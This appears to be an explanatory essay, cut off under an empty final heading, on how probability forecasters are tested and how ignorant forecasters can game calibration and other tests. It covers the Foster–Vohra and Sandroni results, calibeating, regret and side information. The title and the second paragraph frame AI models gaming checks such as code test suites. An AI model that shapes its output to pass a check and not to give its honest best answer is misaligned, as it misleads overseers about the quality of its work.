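# Whether an AI that games its test can still be useful

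## How forecasters are tested, and how a test can be passed without knowledge

Researchers in statistics and economic theory study how much a tester can learn about a forecaster by comparing his probability forecasts with what then happened. The tester can learn almost nothing from a single forecast, because a forecaster who gave rain a 25% chance may have been right even if it rained. So the tester needs a long record and a rule for judging it. Statisticians have worried at least since 1950 that a forecaster who knows the rule will shape his forecasts to suit it, and in the 1990s economists began to find out how bad the problem is. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the results. If a forecaster with the correct probabilities would pass a test, then very often someone who knows only how the test works can pass it too.

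Some economists reply that passing a test without knowledge may matter less than it seems to. People consult forecasters to help them make decisions, and a tester whose decisions turn out well has little reason to care who supplied the forecasts, or why. A similar question arises in AI, where developers accept or reject a model's output by some check, such as a suite of tests for computer code. A model may choose an output because it will pass the check rather than because it is the model's honest best answer. This is gaming the test, whether a person or a machine does it. How useful a gamer is to the tester depends a good deal on what the test measures.

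### Calibration, refinement and the Brier score

The most familiar standard is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political and economic pundits this way. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote his results for 1985 to 2005, in which optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

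To put a number on it, let $a_s$ be 1 if it rains on day $s$ and 0 if it does not, and let $c_s$ be the forecast for that day. After $t$ days, write $n(p)$ for the number of days on which the forecaster said $p$, and $\bar a(p)$ for the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration score is

$$K=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bigl(\bar a(p)-p\bigr)^2 .$$

A score of zero means that every figure matched its frequency exactly. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, ignores the grouping and compares each forecast directly with that day's weather:

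$$B=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(c_s-a_s)^2 .$$

The two have a simple relation. Think of the forecaster as sorting days into bins, one bin for each figure he uses, with the figure as the label on the bin. Within the bin labeled $p$, the average squared distance between label and weather equals the variance of the weather in that bin plus $(\bar a(p)-p)^2$, the squared error of the label. Averaging over all the bins gives

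$$B=K+R,\qquad R=\sum_p \frac{n(p)}{t}\,\bar a(p)\bigl(1-\bar a(p)\bigr).$$

$R$ is the refinement score. It is low when each bin holds days that turned out alike, so a low score means an informative forecaster. $R$ depends only on how the days are sorted into bins, while $K$ depends on the labels. The decomposition dates from the 1960s and 1970s. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) derives the same split for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating the true probability.

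An example in Foster and Vohra's survey separates the two parts. Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Three forecasters get the following scores over any even number of days.

| Forecasts | Calibration score $K$ | Refinement score $R$ | Brier score $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 before each 0, 1 before each 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 before each 0, 0.9 before each 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

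If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain gets a perfect score on a calibration test, but his listeners learn only that it rains half the time. A second forecaster says 0.9 before each rainy day and 0.1 before each dry one. His listeners know the weather a day ahead, but he fails any calibration test strict enough to detect an error of ten percentage points, because it always rains when he says 0.9 and never when he says 0.1.

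His fault is also easier to correct. A listener who notices that every day he forecast "0.1" has been dry can start reading it as 0. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that she can do this as she goes along, whatever the weather, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when he gave that same forecast. In the long run her Brier score is no worse than his refinement score, so she has removed his calibration error and kept his information. No similar correction works for the forecaster who always says 0.5, because relabelling a single repeated forecast can't separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

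Foster and Hart conclude that a tester looking for expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. That seems right, but the tester still has no pass mark. If the weather is a sequence of fair coin tosses, the refinement score will be close to 0.25 for any forecaster, however expert. If the weather has patterns, an expert can do better. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, a spell of rain very probably lasts exactly two days, and a forecaster who has noticed this gets bins with a variance of 0.09. A tester who does not know which sort of weather she is dealing with cannot tell whether 0.25 is a poor score or the best possible. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The natural pass mark there is the entropy of the process (a measure of how unpredictable it is), which the tester would have to know beforehand. Such scores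 are good for comparing two forecasters but much less help in judging one alone.

### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Some tests are so weak that a few lines of instructions defeat them. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a tester who only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The gamer keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes. He forecasts 1 when the total is negative, 0 when it is positive, and 0.5 when it is zero. The total always stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 days his average forecast is within 0.005 of the frequency of rain, and he passes.

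After the first day, a forecaster who follows the recipe simply predicts, with complete certainty, that tomorrow will be like today. The weather in the table alternates, so he is wrong every day from the second day on. He still passes the test, even though his Brier score climbs toward 1, the worst possible.

Calibration is a harder test, because the forecasts have to match the frequency of rain separately at 10%, at 20% and so on. A forecaster who follows a deterministic rule cannot be sure of passing. An opponent who knew the rule could make it rain exactly on the days when the forecast was below 50%, and every figure would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes this as a win for Nature, then shows that the forecaster wins if he may randomize. There is a randomized forecasting rule such that, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and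 every sequence of outcomes, the probability that the calibration error $K$ is below $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ once enough days have passed. This probability comes only from the forecaster's own randomization. The weather can follow any pattern and can even depend on his past forecasts, as long as today's weather does not depend on today's random draw.

Many people did not believe this. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review, saying the result "cannot be true". It circulated as a technical report in 1991 and was published in 1998. Hart found a short proof in 1995, which is worth going through because nearly all later work in the field reuses it.

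The problem can be turned into a game that lasts $T$ days, played between the forecaster and an imaginary rainmaker, who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to look bad. Both players remember everything that has happened, and both may randomize. The forecaster chooses each forecast from $N$ figures evenly spaced between 0 and 1. At the end, his penalty is the average distance between his forecasts and how often it rained on the days he gave them. (Hart uses the distance rather than its square, but when one is small, so is the other.) Because there are finitely many days and figures, each player has a finite, though enormous, number of strategies.

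Next, suppose the forecaster can cheat, because the rainmaker has to reveal his strategy in advance, including the odds of any dice he uses, though not how the dice will fall. Each morning the forecaster works out the probability of rain, given that strategy and the history so far, and announces the nearest figure he is allowed. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to his error. Luck also adds error, since the frequency of rain on a set of days will differ somewhat from the probabilities on those days, but the expected error from luck is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{N/T}$. When $T=N^3$ this is also $1/(2N)$, so the total expected error is at most $1/N$. With ten figures and 1,000 days, that is ten percentage points.

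So the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy the rainmaker might use. But he needs a single strategy that works against all of them, and in general the first doesn't guarantee the second. Hart's illustration is that every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. The first does guarantee the second in the games covered by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. These are two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has finitely many strategies, and both can randomize. If player 1 can secure a certain payoff whenever he knows player 2's randomized strategy, he also has a randomized strategy that secures the same payoff without that knowledge. The forecaster can therefore keep the expected error at or below $1/N$ after $N^3$ days, whatever the weather, without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

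The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't construct one. Others have since written down explicit procedures, some of them very simple. The guarantee takes much longer to hold when the tester wants more precision. By Hart's bound, guaranteeing an expected error of one percentage point takes a million daily forecasts, or about 2,700 years, while guaranteeing ten points takes less than three years.

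A forecaster who runs such a procedure uses only his own past forecasts and the past weather. Foster and Hart point out that he must ignore a barometer even if he has one.

### From calibration to every finite test

Foster and Vohra's survey covers ways to strengthen calibration as a test. Suppose the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 and a forecaster says 0.5 each day. He is calibrated overall, and also on the odd days and the even days taken separately. But the outcome is always 1 on days that follow two zeros, so a tester who checks only those days will find him miscalibrated. More checks of this sort will expose more forecasters who are lazy or mistaken, but not one who knows the checks in advance. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster can be calibrated on all the subsequences picked out by any countable list of checks, and such a list can include every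 check that a computer program could carry out.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, worked from the properties that any reasonable test should have instead of studying particular tests. A finite test is any rule that takes the forecasts and outcomes of $n$ days and returns pass or fail. It passes the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities has at least that chance of passing, whatever process produces the weather. A forecaster can pass it ignorantly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if he has a randomized strategy that gives him at least that chance on every possible sequence of outcomes. Sandroni proved that if a test passes the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$, a forecaster who knows the test can pass it ignorantly with the same probability. Economists call such a test manipulable.

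This is Hart's argument with a different prize, which is 1 if the forecaster passes and 0 if he fails. Suppose the rainmaker reveals his strategy. However elaborate or random it is, it amounts to a random process that generates weather. The forecaster announces the true probabilities of that process, and a test that passes true forecasts will pass him with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Since he has a good reply to each process, a minimax theorem gives him one strategy that works against all of them (Sandroni needed a more general theorem, due to Ky Fan).

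The guarantee that honest experts will pass therefore also lets ignorant forecasters pass. Foster and Vohra trace this to the fact that any lottery over processes is itself a process. The rainmaker gains nothing by mixing processes to confuse the forecaster, because the forecaster could have announced the same mixture. A single day gives some intuition for this. For any forecast of tomorrow's rain, there is a world in which that forecast is exactly correct, so a tester who has promised to pass the truth in every world can hardly fail anybody.

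*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives a simple example of gaming. The tester has a benchmark theory that gives some positive probability to every possible history of $n$ days. The forecaster must submit his own theory beforehand, and he passes if the history that occurs was more probable under his theory than under hers. He can game this test without knowing anything about the future. He copies her benchmark, picks one history at random, sets its probability to zero and divides that probability among the other histories in proportion to their existing probabilities. Every other history is now slightly more probable under his theory than under hers, so he fails only if the history he ruled out occurs. With two outcomes a day there are $2^n$ histories, so his chance of failing is 1 in $2^n$, or 1 in 1,024 over ten days.

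### Keeping the test secret

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Hiding it from him does less to prevent gaming than one would expect.

Suppose the tester draws a test at random from a collection in which every test passes the truth with high probability, and doesn't show the forecaster which one she drew. The draw and the judging together form a single random test, which also passes the truth with high probability. Foster and Vohra observe that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a mixture of known ones. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, prove a version of this for random tests that pass the truth with probability one and judge only the forecasts actually made. They also note that, for some of these random tests, almost any test the tester draws has some sequences of weather that would certainly expose a forecaster who is gaming it. He is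 still likely to pass, because the weather doesn't depend on her draw, and on any one sequence only a small share of the tests she might have drawn would catch him.

The forecaster does need to know the odds with which the tester draws each test. In their 2008 paper, Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy works against all tests. For any way of generating forecasts, there is some test that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least half the time, and some sequence of outcomes on which the strategy fails that test with a probability as close to one as you like. So a tester gains nothing by hiding her draw from someone who knows which tests are in the drawer and how she tends to choose among them. If she can hide those as well, the theorem that lets him pass without knowledge no longer applies. How often a tester can do this is a practical question, and it probably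 gets harder each time she runs a test and people hear how it went.

### Which tests escape

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester must decide after a fixed number of days, but later papers extended it to tests without a deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) let the tester wait as long as she likes, provided that any rejection comes on some finite day and depends only on the data and forecasts up to that day. An ignorant forecaster can still pass such a test, which they call future-independent, with a probability as close as he likes to the one the test guarantees to a forecaster who knows the truth. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) lets the tester see the whole infinite record before deciding. An ignorant forecaster can still pass, as long as the forecasts concern the next day or some finite stretch of days and the test is Borel, a technical condition met by any rule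 a person would actually write down.

Shmaya found exceptions. One is a non-Borel test, whose existence depends on the axiom of choice. In another, the forecaster keeps updating his probability for an event that no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain on infinitely many days. Neither test is of much practical use for choosing a forecaster.

Three properties that Olszewski and Sandroni listed in 2008 make the practical ways around this problem easier to see. A tester wants a test that is unlikely to reject the truth, that is future-independent, and that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. A test can have any two of these properties, but not all three.

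The tester might give up future-independence by asking for a complete theory at the start, one that gives a probability for every day after every possible history, including those that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test of such theories can defeat the gamer, though they had to assume the continuum hypothesis, a disputed axiom about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test in 2009 that doesn't need this assumption. Their result is modest, as they acknowledge. For any method of making up theories, there are sequences of weather on which the gamer is certain to fail, but they do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail. Given any finite list of processes that might be generating the weather, the gamer can make himself almost certain to pass under all of them. Foster and Vohra add that a related test, which always makes its rejections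 after a finite number of days, may take an extremely long time to do so. Many honest forecasters also couldn't take such a test, because someone who will know Tuesday's chance of rain only on Monday has no complete theory to submit at the start.

The other possibility is to weaken the promise that a forecaster who knows the truth will pass. A test that fails everyone cannot be gamed, but it is useless. Pomatto's more sensible approach is for the tester to choose a set of processes in advance, which he calls a paradigm, and reject any theory outside it. This can work because the proof of Sandroni's theorem requires the forecaster to be free to announce whatever mixture the rainmaker is using, and he may not announce a mixture outside the paradigm. Pomatto shows that a paradigm allows a test that gamers cannot beat exactly when some weighted average of its processes is far enough from every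 one of them.

Whether the restriction stops the gamer depends on its details. Olszewski and Sandroni find that the gamer still wins if the tester knows only that the daily chance of rain lies between, say, 20% and 80%, but their theorem no longer applies if she knows that the chance always stays some fixed distance away from 50%. A restricted test also rejects an expert whose true theory lies outside the paradigm, along with the frauds. Economists have studied other ways to prevent gaming, including comparing several forecasters with each other and making the test too computationally hard to game.

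### Two kinds of gamer and two benchmarks

The forecaster in these theorems is an ignorant gamer, who knows nothing about the weather and wants only to pass. A tester might also worry about an expert who knows the true probabilities but has aims of his own. Most of the literature excludes this case by assuming that an expert who knows the truth will report it. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, remark that reporting the truth is often not in the expert's interest, even if he cares only about passing. If he also cares about what the tester does with the forecasts, he has another reason to misreport.

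An informed gamer is a forecaster who knows something about what he is forecasting but still games the test. He can use every strategy available to the ignorant gamer, so the impossibility theorems apply to him unchanged, and he has other strategies besides. In the alternating weather, he can forecast 0.5 every day, get a perfect calibration score and keep the pattern to himself. His record is then identical to that of a forecaster who never noticed the pattern, so the tester cannot tell from it which of them she hired.

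Olszewski and Peski propose that a decision maker judge an adviser by how he affects her decisions. In their model, she has a default action, which she would take with no adviser, and she sets two standards. If the adviser knows nothing, she wants to do no worse than she would have by default. An adviser who meets this lower standard is *harmless*. They call a contract $\varepsilon$-safe if it keeps her within $\varepsilon$ of her default level for every sequence of events and every forecast he might give. If the adviser knows the truth, she wants to do as well as if he had honestly told her what he knows, and an adviser who meets this higher standard is *as good as honest*.

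An adviser can fail a test and still be useful, or pass one and do harm. Suppose it rains every other day, and a tester must decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. She loses one point whenever she chooses wrong. Without advice she leaves the umbrella at home and loses half a point a day on average. An adviser who says 0.1 before dry days and 0.9 before rainy ones fails the calibration test, but he is as useful to her as an honest adviser, because she carries the umbrella whenever he says 0.9 and never loses a point. An adviser who always predicts a repeat of yesterday passes the weak test on averages, but if she believes him, she is wrong nearly every day and loses about twice as much as she would without him.

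An adviser who always says 0.5 is harmless, but he gives her no reason to change her habits, so she goes on losing half a point a day. If he knows nothing, he could not have helped her more than that. If he knows the pattern, she does half a point a day worse than she would with an honest adviser, even though his calibration score is still zero.

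## The view that only decisions matter: why acting on calibrated forecasts leaves no regret

The impossibility theorems are about a tester who wants to find out whether a forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Peski observe that the papers proving them do not specify what she would gain from knowing. Statistical decision theory, as Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s, treats information as a tool for making better decisions. On this view, a decision maker has little use for an expert's forecast if it recommends what she would have done anyway, and she may value forecasts that improve her decisions even if the forecaster is uninformed. Olszewski and Peski conclude that when forecasts serve one particular decision problem, she can reasonably stop requiring that a good test pass every informed expert and fail every uninformed one.

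Foster and Vohra end their survey with the similar point that people care about the payoff from acting on a forecast, and when the forecast is wrong, the wrong action may reduce that payoff only slightly. In such cases the forecaster doesn't have to know the true probabilities. Their example is an investor choosing a money manager. The manager needs to outperform some alternative, and can do so without knowing the true distribution of returns. But Foster and Vohra also caution that managers paid by a known measure of performance have the incentive and the ability to manipulate it.

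James Hannan proved in 1957 that a decision maker who receives forecasts from several sources can combine them so that, in the long run, her average payoff is as high as if she had always followed the best source. She doesn't need to know in advance which source that is, and one of them can be her own default. If the forecasts are calibrated, she can simply believe them.

### An umbrella and a hundred days

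Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3. If the chance of rain is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home gives an average loss of $3p$, so carrying it is better when $p$ exceeds 1/3. Over 100 days, the forecast is 0.6 on 50 days, and it rains on 30 of them. On the other 50 days the forecast is 0.2, and it rains on 10.

A decision maker who acts on these forecasts carries the umbrella on the 0.6 days, for a loss of 50, and gets wet on ten of the 0.2 days, for a loss of 30. Her total loss is 80. It would have been 100 if she had carried the umbrella every day and 120 if she had never carried it. She also would not have done better by changing what she did after just one of the two forecasts. Leaving the umbrella at home on the 0.6 days would have raised her loss on those days from 50 to 90, and carrying it on the 0.2 days would have raised her loss on those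 days from 30 to 50.

This arithmetic uses only the forecasts and the weather, so someone who acts on the forecasts would have the same costs whether they came from a good meteorologist or from a procedure that passes a calibration test without knowledge. It rained on a share $p$ of the days with a forecast of $p$, so the average cost of any action on those days is what it would be if the chance of rain really were $p$. The action that is best if she believes the forecast is therefore also the best one in hindsight.

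Her regret is the amount she could have saved by following the best fixed rule for which action to take on each forecast, chosen after seeing the weather, and here it is zero. If it had rained on 20 of the 50 days with a forecast of 0.2, following the forecasts would have cost 110 and carrying the umbrella every day would have cost 100, so her regret would have been 10, or 0.1 a day. If it had rained on 15 of them, the forecast would still have been ten percentage points too low, but she would have had no regret, because a 30% chance of rain is also too small to justify the umbrella. Foster and Vohra's remark about wrong forecasts with small consequences applies here, because an error adds to her costs only if the forecast and the actual frequency of rain are on opposite sides of 1/3.

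### From one decision to every decision

Foster and Hart make the connection between calibration and regret exact in their 2026 paper. Write $u(a,x)$ for the decision maker's utility when the outcome is $a$ and her decision is $x$, and $x^*(c)$ for the decision that would be best if the forecast $c$ were the true probability. Choosing $x^*(c)$ is called best-replying to the forecast. Now score the forecaster by what his forecast costs her:

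$$L^u(a,c)=-u\bigl(a,x^*(c)\bigr).$$

This is a proper scoring rule, because if the true probability is $d$, then $x^*(d)$ does at least as well on average as any other decision, including the one she would have made with a different forecast. Conversely, any proper scoring rule can be turned into a decision problem in which the decision is which forecast to announce.

Like the Brier score, this score splits into calibration and refinement. Let $U(q,x)$ be the expected utility of decision $x$ when the chance of rain is $q$. In the notation used earlier for bins, the calibration part is

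$$K^u=\sum_p\frac{n(p)}{t}\Bigl[U\bigl(\bar a(p),x^*(\bar a(p))\bigr)-U\bigl(\bar a(p),x^*(p)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For each forecast $p$, the bracket is how much better the best action for the actual frequency of rain would have done than the action she took. The best rule in hindsight improves on her actions by this amount in every bin, so $K^u$ equals her average regret. In the case with 20 rainy days after a forecast of 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home gave an average loss of 1.2 a day in that bin, and carrying it would have given a loss of 1, a difference of 0.2. The bin holds half the days, so $K^u$ is 0.1, which matches the regret found by counting.

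Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster doesn't need a different sort of calibration for each user, even though each has her own $K^u$. For any user with bounded utility, $K^u$ is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary calibration score $K$, and the constant depends only on how much she has at stake. As $K$ goes to zero, so does every such user's regret. The square root is needed because a small error in the forecast can switch the action near a threshold, such as the 1/3 threshold, and the loss can then be proportional to the error. When the best action changes gradually with the forecast, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the error, and the square root is unnecessary.

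Calibration under every bounded proper scoring rule is therefore the same property as no regret for every user with bounded utility. The randomized procedures that make calibration useless as a test of knowledge have this property. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can run one and guarantee that everybody who acts on his forecasts will have almost no regret in the long run. He doesn't need to know what they are deciding or what they have at stake.

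Users still have to judge from a finite record whether forecasts are calibrated, which is hard. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and always match the true probabilities. Because no forecast repeats, each day gets its own bin, and a rule chosen in hindsight can fit every day perfectly. For a user whose loss is the squared error, measured regret is therefore at least 1/9 however long the record, even though true regret is zero. The paper's solution is for the user to round the forecasts before acting on them. With simple rounding, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's apparent error shrinks with the cube root of the number of days, so a record a thousand times as long cuts it to about a tenth. The paper's own measure, which uses softer bins, does better.

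### Forecasts made by correcting past errors

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains defensive forecasting, an explicit procedure for calibration that Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005. The forecaster chooses each forecast to offset the errors he has already made.

The simplest case is the recipe described earlier for matching the average forecast to the overall frequency of rain. Write $S_t$ for the running total of outcomes minus forecasts. After day $t$ its square is

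$$S_t^2=S_{t-1}^2+2(a_t-c_t)S_{t-1}+(a_t-c_t)^2.$$

Forecasting 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative keeps the middle term at zero or below, whether or not it rains. The last term is at most 1, so $S_t^2$ is at most $t$, and the gap between his average forecast and the frequency of rain is at most $1/\sqrt t$.

To be calibrated at every figure, he keeps a total for each forecast $c$ he might make:

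$$S_t(c)=\sum_{s<t}k(c,c_s)\,(a_s-c_s).$$

The weight $k(c,c_s)$ varies smoothly and is largest when the past forecast $c_s$ equals $c$, so $S_t(c)$ mainly reflects whether it rained more or less often than he predicted when he made forecasts near $c$. If $S_t(1)$ is zero or positive, he forecasts 1. If $S_t(0)$ is zero or negative, he forecasts 0. Otherwise $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it crosses zero in between, and he finds the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval. His past errors cancel at that point, so the middle term is again harmless. Finally, because calibration requires randomization, he rounds at random to one of the two nearest figures on a grid. With a grid of tenths, 0.33 becomes 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.3.

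Perdomo and Recht describe this as bookkeeping. The forecaster doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past, or even that the weather is random. Yet the user can act as if each day's weather had been drawn with the probability the forecaster announced. Their argument for low regret has three steps. First, the user's actual loss from best-replying is close to the expected loss under the announced probabilities. Second, under those probabilities, best-replying does at least as well on average as any single fixed action. Third, that fixed action's expected loss is close to its actual loss. The forecaster corrects his errors in a way that keeps both approximations close. For squared-error loss, their bound puts the average regret against the best fixed action at no more than 0.1 after 800 days, for any sequence of outcomes.

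### Calibration for a particular decision

When a forecast has to cover many possible outcomes instead of just rain or no rain, the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster at every figure without making him less accurate grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a weaker condition called decision calibration, which applies to a given decision problem with finitely many actions. A forecaster is decision calibrated if, when his forecasts are grouped by the action they recommend, the average forecast in each group equals the average outcome. In the umbrella problem there are two groups, the forecasts above 1/3 and the forecasts below it.

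This condition allows large errors within a group. Suppose that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 are equally common, and that it rains on 20% of the 0.5 days and on all of the 0.7 days. The average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 60%, so the forecaster is decision calibrated for this group. A user who knew these frequencies would leave the umbrella at home on the 0.5 days, which would reduce her average loss on those days from 1 to 0.6. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if she knows only that he is decision calibrated, best-replying is minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case over all the frequencies of rain that decision calibration allows.

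In the umbrella example, following the forecasts gives her the same average loss under all of those frequencies. Carrying the umbrella always gives a loss of 1, and her average loss on the days she leaves it at home depends only on how often it rains across all those days, which decision calibration fixes. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other rule beats following them. Every other rule therefore has a worst case at least as bad as that of following the forecasts.

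Earlier work had shown that decision calibration leaves no swap regret, which means that the user could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time she took it. A rule that treats the 0.5 days and the 0.7 days differently can still do better, and in the example one does. The minimax result gives her a reason to follow the forecasts anyway, if she is cautious and cannot find out which rule that is. The result assumes that she cares only about her average payoff, with no extra aversion to risk.

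If the forecasts fall short of decision calibration, a cautious user may do better by adjusting them. Kiyani and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict daily bicycle rentals and had a simulated manager choose among three staffing levels. The network's forecasts met a condition weaker than decision calibration, which follows from the usual way of training such models. On ordinary test data, following the forecasts gave an average utility of 0.474, and a cautious rule gave 0.463. When the researchers changed the outcomes to make following the forecasts as harmful as the weaker condition allowed, following them gave 0.393 and the cautious rule gave 0.412.

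### The objection that base rates are enough

A forecaster can leave his users with no regret while telling them almost nothing. The table compares four ways of forecasting the weather in the umbrella example, where it rains on 40 days out of 100.

| Forecasts | Cost of following them | Lowest cost of any fixed rule based on them | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every day | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 on 50 days and 0.2 on 50, as before | 80 | 80 | 0 |
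| 1 before each rainy day, 0 before each dry one | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.3 before each rainy day, 0 before each dry one | 120 | 40 | 80 |

The forecaster who gives the base rate every day costs his user 60 more than the one who predicts the weather perfectly, though neither leaves her any regret. Regret measures how well she used the forecasts she had, while the third column depends on how informative they were. That column is the refinement score for this decision, plus the 40 she must pay for umbrellas even with perfect forecasts.

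Perdomo and Recht accept a version of this point. Low regret makes predictions only about as good as the baseline they are measured against, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline is any good. A forecaster can choose a more demanding baseline. For example, if he also observes temperature and air pressure, he can use a similar procedure to do about as well as the best linear formula based on them. But if no linear formula predicts rain, matching the best one doesn't help much.

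Foster and Hart offer a different reply, which they call calibeating. It means getting a Brier score no worse than a reference forecaster's refinement score, as the correction described earlier does. The last row of the table shows how much this can save. Someone who believes these forecasts never carries an umbrella and pays 120 per 100 days, more than in any other row. But it rained every time the forecast was 0.3, and once she treats 0.3 as 1, she pays 40. The 80 she saves equals her regret from believing the forecasts.

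In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart ask whether the correction helps with every decision. Calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In their example, a reference forecaster says 0.2 on five days, one of them rainy, and 0.8 on five days, four of them rainy. His refinement score is 0.16. A rival facing the same ten days says 0.5 on six of them, three of which are rainy, and predicts the other four correctly with certainty. The rival's Brier score is 0.15, which is below 0.16, so he calibeats the reference forecaster. Suppose a user loses one point whenever she carries an umbrella on a dry day or leaves it at home on a rainy one. She loses two points by following the reference forecaster and three by following the rival, because the rival's forecasts are informative on only four days and don't help her choose on the other six.

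The simplest way to calibeat, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on past days with that forecast, can also go badly wrong when a decision changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the weather alternates between dry and rainy, starting with a dry day, and the reference forecaster always gives the same forecast. The corrected forecast is then the frequency of rain so far. From the second day on, it is 1/2 before each dry day and below 1/2, but approaching it, before each rainy day. A user who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 is therefore wrong every day from then on. She would have been wrong only half the time if she had always left the umbrella at home.

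Foster and Hart sort the days by both the reference forecast and the corrected forecast, and use a randomized procedure that is calibrated within each combination of the two. They call the result proper calibeating. The guarantee holds for all bounded utilities at once, and each user gains at least the regret she would have had from believing the reference forecaster. The method extends to several reference forecasters if one sorts the days by all of their forecasts together.

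This answers the objection when some forecaster has information and sorts the days in a way that reflects it. Calibeating doesn't help with a forecaster who says 0.4 every day, just as relabelling didn't help with the one who always said 0.5.

### The objection from side information

The user often knows something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose that in the umbrella example she owns a barometer. On the 50 days with a forecast of 0.2, it reads low on 15 days, including all ten rainy days. If she carries the umbrella on those 15 days, her total loss is 15, compared with 30 if she trusts the forecast. The forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, and trusting them still leaves her with no regret compared with other rules that use only the forecast.

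In a 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that people overlook this restriction when they say that a decision maker can do no better than trust calibrated predictions. The claim is true if the decision maker has no other information. But organizations often keep a human expert in the loop because they expect the expert to have information the model lacks, and if they wanted the expert to follow its predictions blindly, they could automate the decision. Hullman cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that calibrated predictions may not be enough for a decision maker with additional information to find the best policy. She adds that calibration does not guarantee that an individual decision is sound. Two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities, which is awkward for a doctor who may have to defend the decision about that patient.

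Side information also affects whether an adviser is harmless. Suppose it rains every other day, and the user has noticed. By default she carries an umbrella only on the day after a dry one, so she never gets wet and her average loss is 0.5 a day. A forecaster who always gives a 0.5 chance of rain is calibrated, and her best reply to his forecasts is to carry the umbrella every day, for a loss of 1 a day. She has no regret in Foster and Hart's sense, but her loss is twice what it would have been without him. Calibration protects her against doing worse than any fixed action, but not against doing worse than a default that uses information missing from the forecasts.

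The stakes of a decision can also be side information. Suppose that on ten of the days with a 20% chance of rain she is carrying papers, and would lose 4 instead of 3 by getting wet. Her expected loss is 0.8, so she still leaves the umbrella at home. If the ten rainy days are those ten, she loses 40 instead of the 10 she would have lost by carrying umbrellas, though the forecasts are as well calibrated as before. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a condition that rules this out. The forecasts must add up to the number of rainy days within each set of days with the same stakes. Her total expected utility then equals the total she receives over a finite run of days, with no assumption about what generates the weather.

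In principle, the same remedy works for the barometer and for the papers. The reference forecaster in calibeating doesn't have to be a person or issue probabilities, so the user can treat a barometer reading as one more forecast and sort the days by it. She can do the same with the day's stakes. But ten possible forecasts and ten barometer readings make a hundred bins, each of which needs its own record. In Foster and Hart's bound for the simple correction method, the error grows in proportion to the number of bins, so with ten times as many bins she needs somewhat more than ten times as many days for the same guarantee. Some information is also hard to sort by, such as a doctor's sense of a patient's mood, which is one of Hullman's examples.

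## Tests and contracts under which a false expert does no harm

A user who follows calibrated forecasts has no regret, but she can still do worse than her default if she knew something the forecasts left out. Some economists address this by building her default into the test. A fraud may still pass, but he should not be able to leave her worse off than her default. Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, do this with a test of theories. Olszewski and Peski do it with a menu of contracts, and they also want an informed expert to be effectively honest.

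### A test built on the tester's own theory

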